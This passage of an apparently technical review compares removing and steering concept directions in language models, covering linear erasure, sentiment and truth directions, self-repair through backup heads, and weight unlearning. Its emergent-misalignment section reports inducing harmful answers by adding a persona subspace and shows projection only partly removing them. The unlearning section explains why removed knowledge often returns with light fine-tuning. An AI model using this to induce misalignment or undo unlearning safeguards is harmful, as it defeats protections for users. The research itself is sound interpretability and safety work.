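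Both edits removed one dimension at the same layer and set the component along the direction to its median instead of zero, so a shift in the average activation is unlikely to explain the difference. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, so if R-LACE had found exactly the difference in class means, projecting out the probe's direction would have left 80% of that difference.

The researcher first described the two directions the wrong way round, then corrected the mistake. The classes separate most cleanly along the probe's direction but differ by larger amounts along R-LACE's, and the size of the difference influenced the text more than how cleanly the classes separated. The researcher then accepted Haghighatkhah and colleagues' geometric explanation. As the section on linear erasure explains, the direction that best separates two classes need not be the one whose removal makes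 them inseparable.

In a follow-up test, reversing gender had more effect than removing it. For one prompt about a man, the unedited model wrote "he" in all three completions. It still did so in two of three after the researcher set each activation's component along R-LACE's direction to the median, and in none after the researcher moved that component an equal distance past the median. Three completions are too few to measure the difference, but we would expect reversal to have the larger effect because it moves each activation twice as far along the same line.

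A large effect on the text does not prove that an edit removed only gender. In GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model, removing R-LACE's direction harmed the output on every topic.

Another small experiment compared six ways of finding a direction in Llama-2-7B-chat for how pleasant a situation is. Most of the directions, including the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", could steer the text towards a more positive or negative tone. But projecting out the "Love" and "Hate" direction, or that of a logistic-regression probe, did not visibly change a new probe's accuracy. Projecting out the difference in means worked about as well as LEACE.

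Even with those two erasers, a new probe scored somewhat above chance when the researchers trained it on examples they had not used to fit the edit. Linear erasure is guaranteed only on the data used to fit it, and a second sample will have slightly different means. The researchers also held steering and removal to unequal standards, since they judged steering by the tone of the text and removal by how well a new probe could detect the concept.

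The choice of direction also affects addition, though usually less. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the difference in means steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering. They did not test removal, so we can't conclude from their results whether projecting out the same intermediate direction would work well.

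### When a direction detects and steers but does not silence

A small independent study from April 2026 used the same directions to detect a behaviour, steer it and silence it by projection. It compared difference-in-means and logistic-regression directions in four combinations of model and behaviour. Every direction could steer the behaviour, and larger pushes had larger effects.

Removing a direction worked much less consistently, and neither way of finding the direction was reliably better. In one combination, removing either direction reduced the behaviour. For sycophancy in a Llama-3 model, removing the difference in means worked, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect. In another combination, removing the logistic-regression direction worked, while removing the difference in means made the behaviour 3 percentage points more common. In the last one, removing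 the difference in means failed, and removing the logistic-regression direction failed at three of the four training checkpoints tested.

The study attributes the failures of the difference in means to confounds. If the examples that show a behaviour are also more formal than the others, the difference in means includes both the behaviour and formality, and formality may make up most of it.

Suppose the first coordinate drives the behaviour and the second represents formality. The class means are (1, 3) with the behaviour and (−1, −3) without it, so the difference in means is (2, 6). A new prompt at (1, 0) evokes the behaviour but is neutral in formality. Subtracting (2, 6) gives (−1, −6), which turns the behaviour off but also makes the text very informal. Projecting the same direction out gives (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of the behaviour signal.

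On the original examples, though, projection moves both class means to (0, 0). Projecting out the difference in means always makes the class averages equal along every direction, including the one that drives the behaviour. A confound alone therefore cannot explain the failure at the layer and on the data used to compute the direction. The explanation also requires test prompts in which behaviour and formality do not vary together, or another mechanism, such as a later layer that restores the signal. The behaviour could also persist after the class averages become equal if zero lies where the model still produces it.

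The study covers only two behaviours in four model families, which is too few to show how common such failures are. The cut-off for its confound test was also chosen on the same data used to evaluate the test. According to the summary, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the results table gives 0.49, about chance, for one of them. So it is not surprising that removing that direction failed to silence the behaviour. The sycophancy result is more informative, because removing a direction that could detect and steer the behaviour made no clear difference.

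### Removing part of speech from one layer or from all of them

Elazar and colleagues used INLP for amnesic probing, their test of which concepts BERT's predictions depend on. *LEACE* repeated the test for part of speech, editing one layer at a time, and the layer where erasure had the largest effect depended on the method. It was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE, which had only a mild effect up to layer 8.

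INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17, so the damage at layer 6 is poor evidence that BERT uses part of speech there. Removing so many dimensions also limited amnesic probing to one layer at a time because, according to Belrose and colleagues, applying INLP at several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish.

LEACE's smaller edits made it possible to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. Belrose and colleagues did this in seven language models and measured how well each still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random dimensions and scored a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

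| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE at every layer | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech information made LLaMA 7B need two and a half times as many bits to encode text, while random removal made no difference. We would expect a noticeable effect, because part of speech matters for predicting almost every word.

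But the edit may have removed more than part-of-speech information. After it, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so some of the damage must have another cause, such as activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive. The size of the effect also depends on the eraser. SAL, which does not adjust for correlations between features, raised LLaMA 7B's score to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues interpret this as collateral damage and note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

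Random removal is also a weaker control than it looks, because removing the same number of dimensions may not change the activations by the same amount. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for very little of any activation. The sentiment experiments below test how much this matters.

### The same direction at one layer and at eighty

The derailing experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* comes closest to a direct comparison of removing a direction and adding it. Llama 3.3 70B derails when it answers a slightly awkward request, such as one for a message with an unkind premise, with a clarifying question. The researcher computed the difference in means at layer 40 of 80 on 50 prompts and tested it on another 50. In the test, the researcher added the vector at layer 40 alone and projected the same direction out at all 80 layers.

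| Edit | Layers edited | Responses that derailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% |
| Add 12 units | 1 | 86% |
| Subtract 3 units | 1 | 16% |
| Subtract 6 units | 1 | 4% |
| Subtract 12 units | 1 | 0% |
| Project out | 80 | 18% |

The projection figure comes from the first of the two runs described in the opening section, where the rate without edits was 42%. The second run swapped the two halves of the prompts and produced a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the first.

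Subtraction and projection used the same direction, and both were meant to stop derailing. Subtracting the direction at one layer eliminated derailing in this sample, but projecting it out at 80 layers did not. The difference therefore doesn't come from comparing a good steering direction with a bad probe direction, or inducing a behaviour with suppressing it.

Strength probably explains much of the difference. A typical activation at that layer has a length of 12.1, so the largest push is as long as the activation. Subtraction can move the component along the direction far below zero and outweigh other influences that favour derailing, while projection only sets it to zero. Subtracting 3 units had about the same effect as projection. The text stayed fluent even with the largest pushes, so the larger effect of subtraction was not simply due to breaking the model.

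Editing 80 layers may also miss part of the behaviour, because the direction came from layer 40 and other layers may represent the behaviour along somewhat different directions. LEACE avoids this problem by fitting a new edit at each layer. Without testing layer-specific edits on derailing, we cannot tell whether the remaining cases come from an imperfect direction or from something else in the network that carries the behaviour.

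### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested both removing and adding directions that represent sentiment, or how positive or negative a text is. They used several methods to find these directions from short invented film reviews. One method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping activations along it between a positive and a negative review changes the model's answer as much as possible.

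The addition experiment started with a glowing film review and added increasingly large negative multiples of a sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became more negative as the multiples grew, but stayed at least partly coherent. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

The removal experiment used real film reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Projecting out the trained direction at every token and every layer reduced it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the edit removed 38 of the 50 percentage points above chance. Projecting out random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

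The choice of direction mattered a great deal for real reviews. In Pythia-1.4B, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment components of paired positive and negative phrases at a single layer. The swap flipped 53.5% of the model's answers with the trained direction but only 17.4% with the difference in means, which had flipped 81.8% on the invented reviews. So the difference in means is not always the most effective direction to edit, even though projecting it out guarantees linear erasure at the layer where we compute it. Tigges and colleagues warn that a direction trained for its effect may overfit or push activations outside their normal range.

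The model also stores copies of sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas cut accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the effect of removing it everywhere. The model collects information about the preceding phrase at the comma and uses it later.

A separate test used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. With the model's attention patterns fixed, replacing the information at the commas weakened the model's preference for the right mood by 37%, and replacing the information in the rest of the phrase weakened that preference by 38%. The copies at punctuation became more important as more text followed the phrase. When Tigges and colleagues added 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the full stops mattered 1.15 times as much as the phrases.

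Removing sentiment only from words such as *loves* and *hates* would leave it in the other places that carry it. An experimenter who adds a vector doesn't need to know where those places are, as long as the vector is strong enough to outweigh the sentiment they carry.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found that removal had a much weaker effect in two small Qwen models. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and fear, and removed at a single layer the seven-dimensional space these directions span. Accuracy fell by 9.3 and 9.7 points on tweets, but by only 1.5 and 4.2 points on film reviews.

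They also steered along a sentiment direction, the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative texts. Moving each activation along this direction by 5% of its length changed the model's preference between the labels "positive" and "negative" by 0.4 to 2.3 units of log-probability. The best of 50 random directions changed it by 0.2 to 0.6.

Khan and colleagues steered along the sentiment direction itself but removed only the emotion space, which contained 41 to 59% of that direction's squared length. The removal therefore left 64 to 77% of the gap between positive and negative texts. They did not report results for projecting out the sentiment direction, so we cannot conclude from their results that sentiment is easy to steer but hard to remove.

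Removing the same number of random dimensions can be a misleading control because it may change the activations much less. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, removing the emotion space changed 4.7% of the activations' squared length in one model and 8.1% in the other, compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for a random space of the same size. They therefore scaled down the emotion edit until it changed the activations as much as the random one. The scaled edit still reduced accuracy on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than random removal did. On film reviews the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

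Scaling the edit to match the random edit makes for a fairer test of whether the direction is special but a poor test of erasure. The scaled edit must have removed only about two-fifths of the emotion component in one model and one-fifth in the other. We would expect small effects when most of the component is still there.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports larger drops, of 5 to 37 points in three models, after projecting out a single axis from negative to positive emotion. Removing random directions lowered the score by less than one point. The score comes from a probe trained before the edit, not from the model's own answers. The drops therefore show that this probe relied on the axis, but a new probe might recover sentiment from the edited activations, and the model might have other ways of using it.

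### Truth

Adding a direction can almost completely reverse a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark asked models to label statements as true or false and measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They then added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and calculated

(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

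A value of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it had for true ones. The researchers scaled the direction so that adding it once would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. This makes the result easier to interpret than one obtained with an arbitrarily large push.

In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference in means to false statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true ones scored 0.97. *MURANO* (2026) repeated the experiment and got 0.88 and 0.98. The direction came from statements about cities and their negations, but it also worked on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so it was not specific to the topic. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along truth vectors switched the labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. That paper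 used the best layer and strength for each case, which made the test easier to pass.

Subtracting a truth direction from a true statement's representation is still steering, because it moves the representation to where those of false statements usually lie. Removing the direction should instead leave the model with no basis for labeling the statement true or false. These results therefore show that the truth direction is enough to change the label either way, but not whether it is necessary for the model to label statements.

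Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place steering and removal on a single scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. A dose λ then sets a neuron's activation relative to its values on the two statements. At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its original value, at λ = −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between them. Removing the difference between the statements means setting λ to 0, while strong steering can go well past −1.

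Setting an activation to zero can give a dose far from the neutral one. In the earlier example, feminine nouns lay at 7 along the gender direction and masculine nouns at 3, so setting both to 0 gives a dose of −2.5 for feminine nouns and +2.5 for masculine ones. Both doses lie outside the normal range of −1 to +1, so the edit steers the model as well as removing the difference between the genders.

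In four models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried much of the true-or-false verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, a dose of −1, reduced the models' average preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the value of one neuron was enough. The models still favoured the right verdict on average, so other components must also carry it. If the effect of the dose is roughly linear, setting these neurons to the neutral value would reduce that preference by only about half as much.

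Ahmad and colleagues also found neurons that normally counteract the verdict and do so less when the components that mainly carry it weaken. The next section covers this kind of self-repair.

Part of the difficulty may be that "truth" covers several concepts. In steering tests on 1,024 factual questions, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions fitted to one kind of truth generally worked better than a direction shared by all kinds. The exception was a direction for sycophantic falsehoods, which did more harm than the shared one. The better directions mostly raised the model's confidence in answers it already got right rather than correcting wrong ones. Removing only the shared direction could leave the more specific ones in place, still carrying information about truth.

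Behaviours that share a label can also differ greatly in complexity. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, one direction is enough to control refusal that comes from safety training, but even five do not fully control refusal that comes from an instruction.

### Emergent misalignment

Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same responses with the speaker described as either reckless or careful, and computed a small subspace from the differences in activations.

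Adding this subspace to the original model made it misaligned. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the responses remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, so steering at the highest strength produced more misalignment than fine-tuning.

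Projecting the subspace out of the fine-tuned model as it generated text removed only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17 to 52%), even though the same subspace was enough to produce the behaviour. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect.

The two tests are not perfectly matched, because the first induced misalignment in an ordinary model, while the second tried to suppress it in a fine-tuned one, which may have gained additional carriers of misalignment. Nadaf also edited only three of the 48 layers, so later layers could have restored some of what the projection removed. Nadaf acknowledges that the test cannot show whether misalignment persisted because the model had other routes to it or because the edit was too weak.

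Projection was far more effective during fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed the subspace on every forward pass of training, misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. The edited model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not independent evidence of what the edit removed. But the intervention may have prevented the model from learning to play a bad character at all.

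Subtraction during training can have the opposite effect from projection. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 7B model in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the constant push. Projection leaves no component along the direction at the edited layers, so training cannot compensate in the same way. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that the two operations are not interchangeable.

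Nadaf also tried to remove the subspace after fine-tuning by editing the weights that write to the residual stream. To test whether the edit had removed the disposition or only hidden it, Nadaf measured how strongly the subspace had to be added before misalignment returned. Removal should have raised this threshold, but it stayed at 0.15, and about 97% of the subspace extracted from the edited model lay inside the one the edit was meant to remove. Nadaf attributes the failure to the choice of weight directions, which overlapped with the direction of misalignment no more than expected by chance.

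## What happens when parts of a network are removed

When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, is the most direct evidence that networks have spare ways to produce the same output. But only some self-repair happens because another component also carries the concept. In other cases, a later component that had been counteracting the disabled one stops doing so, or the final rescaling of the activation enlarges whatever is left.

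### Direct and total effects

To measure self-repair, we compare two effects of the same removal. The total effect is the change in the model's output when we replace a component's contribution and let every later component recompute its output. The direct effect is the change when we hold the other components at their original values. Researchers usually measure both in logits, the scores for possible next tokens that a model converts into probabilities.

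*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If the logit falls by only 0.2 when we remove the head, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This comparison works best for components that write directly to the output. Early layers act mostly through later ones, so they have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

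"Removing" a component can mean setting its output to zero, to its average, or to what it produces on unrelated text. As with projection, the replacement value can itself change the result.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first clear case came from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. Three attention heads, which they called "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

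Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name mover heads with averages over similar sentences containing unrelated names. They expected the model to fail, but its preference for *Mary* over *John*, measured as a difference in logits, fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying *Mary*, and they called the eight most influential ones *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had tended to copy *John*.

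Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on other prompts. The preference for the right name fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately. We would expect this from an OR circuit, in which either group can do the job alone.

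To check that the backups caused the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but fixed the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The model lost a further 0.57 logits, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had grown. Other parts of the model presumably adjusted when the backups were held fixed.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, which encourages robustness. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

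"The Hydra Effect" tested a language model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the experiment removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The late MLP layers, which process each token position separately and often lower the score (logit) of the most likely token, also lowered it less than before. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

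It is unclear why training would produce this ability, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work without it, but they did not test this.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Those two experiments used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected and gave the right token a higher score than before the removal.

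Part of the repair came from normalization, the step that rescales an activation to a standard length before the model turns it into logits. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so normalization enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head increases the scaling factor by 2%. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does.

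In Pythia-160M, only normalization comes after the last layer's attention heads, so only normalization can compensate for removing one. Setting one such head's output to zero strengthened normalization's rescaling on every token tested. When Rushing and Nanda instead replaced the output with the head's output on unrelated text, the rescaling strengthened on 91% of tokens. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

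Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as only a rough guide. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, so cases where normalization made things worse count as zero.

Later studies found a smaller role for normalization. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments to normalization. Their intervention replaces a neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement, which need not shorten the activation. The choice of measure probably matters too. They measured the difference between the scores of two answers, which is usually smaller than the score of one token. If the logit of 15 in the example were a difference of 4.6, the same 2% would restore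 only about 0.08.

### Releasing a brake

Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to small sets of neurons that partly cancel an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the usual definition, the model has repaired 70% of the head's lost contribution.

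This kind of repair does not make a concept harder to erase. The head and the neuron together added only 0.3x, and the removal eliminates all of it. We overestimated the head's effect because we ignored the neuron that partly cancelled it. If a backup head makes up for the loss instead, the concept still affects the output and we have more to remove.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of a response that was already there. In the truth experiments described in the last section, they also measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at different doses λ. The contribution followed a straight line,

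contribution = own + γλ

where, as before, λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the neurons that mainly carry the verdict are at their neutral value. A component that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then rise, but the straight line predicted intermediate doses well. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more as the main signal weakened.

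For erasure, a unit's "own" value (what it contributes once the main signal is gone) matters more than its slope, γ, because both a brake and a second carrier can have a negative slope. A brake with own = 0 and γ = −0.7 contributes −0.7 in the intact model and nothing after the main signal is removed. A second carrier with own = 1 and γ = −0.6 contributes 0.4 in the intact model and 1 after the removal, so information about the verdict must reach it by another route.

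Ahmad and colleagues also found negative slopes for all seven heads that followed their law in GPT-2 small's name task. These heads may well have been responding to the name movers all along, but a backup head that copies *Mary* from the sentence still gives the network a second way to reach the answer. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, with units chosen because they write words such as *true* or *lie*, so we cannot assume the same law explains self-repair elsewhere.

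### Larger and newer models

Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the name task. They removed heads that copy the right name and compared the models at the point where this had cut the heads' direct contribution by 0.5 logits. They then measured how much of that loss was recovered because copy-suppression heads, which lower the predicted name's logit, lowered it less.

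| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by weaker suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored by other components and normalization | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Change in the model's preference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The smallest model repaired the whole loss and slightly more, while the largest repaired about a quarter of it. Most of the difference comes from the copy-suppression heads, which normally cancel about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so releasing that suppression restores more in the smallest model. Real backups were also less effective in the largest model. In a separate test, other attention heads made up about 80% of what was still missing in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues found the same overall trend in another model family, OPT.

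If self-repair keeps weakening as models grow, early work on GPT-2 small overstates it for the much larger models now in use. But size cannot be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues saw about 70% of the loss restored in a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Backups also exist outside GPT-2. Gong and colleagues looked in eight other models for heads that become more important after others are removed. They focused on induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In all eight models, adding the heads they found to an incomplete account of the behaviour improved that account more than adding random heads did. However, a head's score was only weakly related to how much repair it performed, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 across 12 tests.

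Some concepts may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive, removed them, and searched the rest of each network with the same method. The search found almost nothing else that could represent this distinction. It could have missed a backup spread over many connections. If the method scored connections in the undamaged model, it could also have missed a backup that stays inactive until the main circuit fails.

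Even when nothing has been removed, layers can partly undo each other's work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this pattern, so backup heads do not depend on it.

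When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote something similar in its place, especially early in the network. The next layer may therefore also oppose steering, but we can steer more strongly, and the layer starts to correct less effectively once the contribution exceeds twice its normal size. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs very large pushes, though they scaled a layer's own output and did not test steering vectors.

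### Four kinds of redundancy

A removal can fail for several reasons, and each needs a different test. In the French phrase *la petite table ronde* (the small round table), for example, the article and both adjectives also mark *table* as feminine.

Gender may be spread across correlated directions in one layer, slightly shifting many of the numbers in the activation for *table*, as in the earlier example with 100 coordinates. We can test for this by applying LEACE at that layer and training a new linear probe on the result. If the new probe can't detect gender, but probes still could after we removed single directions, the copies were in one layer and choosing a better direction solves the problem. We still have to check the model's output, because the concept may also exist elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

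A model can hold copies of a concept at several token positions. For example, it can still get the gender of *table* from *la*, *petite* or *ronde* after we erase it at *table*. Tigges and colleagues found similar copies when they removed sentiment at commas. To test for copies, we can erase the concept at each position separately and then at all of them in the same layer. If only the joint edit changes the output, the positions hold spare copies.

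Even after we erase gender at every position in a layer, a later layer may recompute it from the noun's identity. We can check for this by training probes on the layers after the edit. If a linear probe fails right after the edit but succeeds a few layers later, the model has either recomputed gender or turned a nonlinear trace of it into a linear one. A nonlinear probe at the edited layer can help distinguish these cases, although its failure would not prove that no trace was left.

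We can also test whether a later component starts helping only after the removal. We can fix its output at the value it had in the intact model, which blocks any new response, or delete it, which also removes whatever it was already contributing. If fixing the output makes performance worse, the component was responding to the removal. If only deleting it makes performance worse, it was already doing the same job in the intact model.

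We cannot find every backup by studying the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method therefore compares the effect of removing each head before and after the main heads are removed, and measures how much that effect grows. On GPT-2 small, where the main heads were the three name movers, it ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did not reveal the backups, even when it did similar damage, so the result was specific to the name movers.

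A sparse autoencoder may split one concept over several features. For gender, it might have one feature for feminine nouns ending in *-tion* and another for feminine household objects. Removing one feature then affects only some nouns, or only part of the signal. But the model itself may still represent gender along a single direction, in which case the split exists only in the autoencoder's description. To find out, we can remove the whole group of features and compare the result with projecting out the difference in means. If the single projection works as well as removing the group, we have no reason to think the model holds separate copies of the concept.

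These kinds can occur together. A concept might be split over features at each of several positions and also return in a later layer, so a test that finds one kind does not rule out the others.

### Why one study chose steering

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant persona, assigned roles such as a talking dog, and characters in stories. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it, so they tested features by steering with them instead.

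They give two reasons why removing a feature may not reveal its role. The autoencoder may have split the concept, so that other features still carry it, or the model may recover the same information from another token position. They also allowed for splitting when selecting features. Assuming that a concept typically splits into about 2.5 features, they expected each one to be active in only 40% of the relevant examples, and they used that percentage as the minimum for selecting a feature at most positions. The 2.5 comes from measurements on other autoencoders, so the study does not show how much splitting occurred in this one.

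Both explanations are plausible, but Danilov and colleagues did not report the tests that would distinguish between them, such as removing a group of features or editing several positions together. The failed removals may also mean the model does not normally rely on those features.

Steering, which added or subtracted each feature at twice its highest observed activation, made the effects easier to see. Subtracting certain features linked to vivid storytelling made characters start talking like the assistant, and subtracting two of these features together had the strongest effect. Steering this strongly does much more than removing a feature, because it can outweigh the copies that remain, as in the three-copy network.

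Steering can also make irrelevant directions look important. Danilov and colleagues ran the same steering test, which required a consistent change in the text, on 50 random directions per layer. At the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed. Most of those effects had no clear theme, and none made the model behave more like the assistant, so the study's main findings about the assistant do not appear to be a general effect of strong steering. Still, a direction can pass the test without having a role in the model, and removing a single feature can cause the opposite error by hiding a real role.

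Rushing and Nanda warn that removal also takes a model outside its normal operation, because ablation may create activations that no input would ever produce. They recommend either not replacing activations with zeros or holding normalization fixed. The same concern applies to steering at twice a feature's highest activation. To tell whether several parts of a network carry a concept, we would want smaller ablations and smaller steering edits that keep activations close to values that occur on real text.

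## Whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights

The edits described so far mostly act on activations while a model runs, so whoever runs the model can switch them off. Unlearning instead changes the weights to try to remove knowledge permanently. Current methods can stop a model from giving unwanted answers, but a little further training often brings them back. In the best-controlled experiments, an unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, so some trace must have stayed in the weights. Other reports of recovery are harder to interpret, because the extra training may teach the model something new.

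### Three ways to change the weights

An unlearning method usually needs a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, by minimising

−L(forget) + α·L(retain)

where L is the usual prediction loss and α sets how much the retain set matters. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, also tried training a model on wrong answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, included a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to treat every next token as equally likely when it reads the forget set.

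All these losses depend only on the model's outputs. Any change to the weights that stops the model from giving the answer will lower them, and nothing favours a change that deletes the fact over one that blocks it.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations at chosen layers. It minimises

‖h(forget) − r‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the activation, r is a fixed random vector and h₀ is the activation in the original model. On the target topic, the model learns to send its activations towards r, while on other text it learns to leave them where they were. This is close to building a steering vector into the weights and switching it on for a single topic. If every activation on that topic landed exactly on r, a probe at that layer could not tell one question from another. But later layers may still be able to recall the facts when they receive a normal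 activation, in which case further training only has to undo the detour.

Other methods look for the parameters that hold the concept and edit them. If a layer writes Wx to the residual stream and u is a unit vector, replacing W with W − uuᵀW stops the layer from writing along u, which has the same effect as projecting u out of the layer's contribution on every run. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses an edit of this kind, called SNMF. It breaks the activity of each MLP layer into patterns shared by small groups of neurons, uses another AI model to identify the patterns that match the concept, and removes the matching directions from the layer's weights. The paper compares SNMF with RMU and with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress the sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the target text. Like projection, edits to chosen parameters can miss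 other parts of the network that carry the concept.

### Tests that a model can pass without forgetting

Suppose a classifier recognises the ten digits and we delete its output for the digit 3. It will never answer 3 again, but its hidden layers are unchanged. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. For any unlearned model, we can build another that gives the same output on every input, but whose hidden layer also holds all the features of the original model, connected to the output by weights of zero. Any score based only on outputs would be the same for both models, so it can't show that the knowledge is gone.

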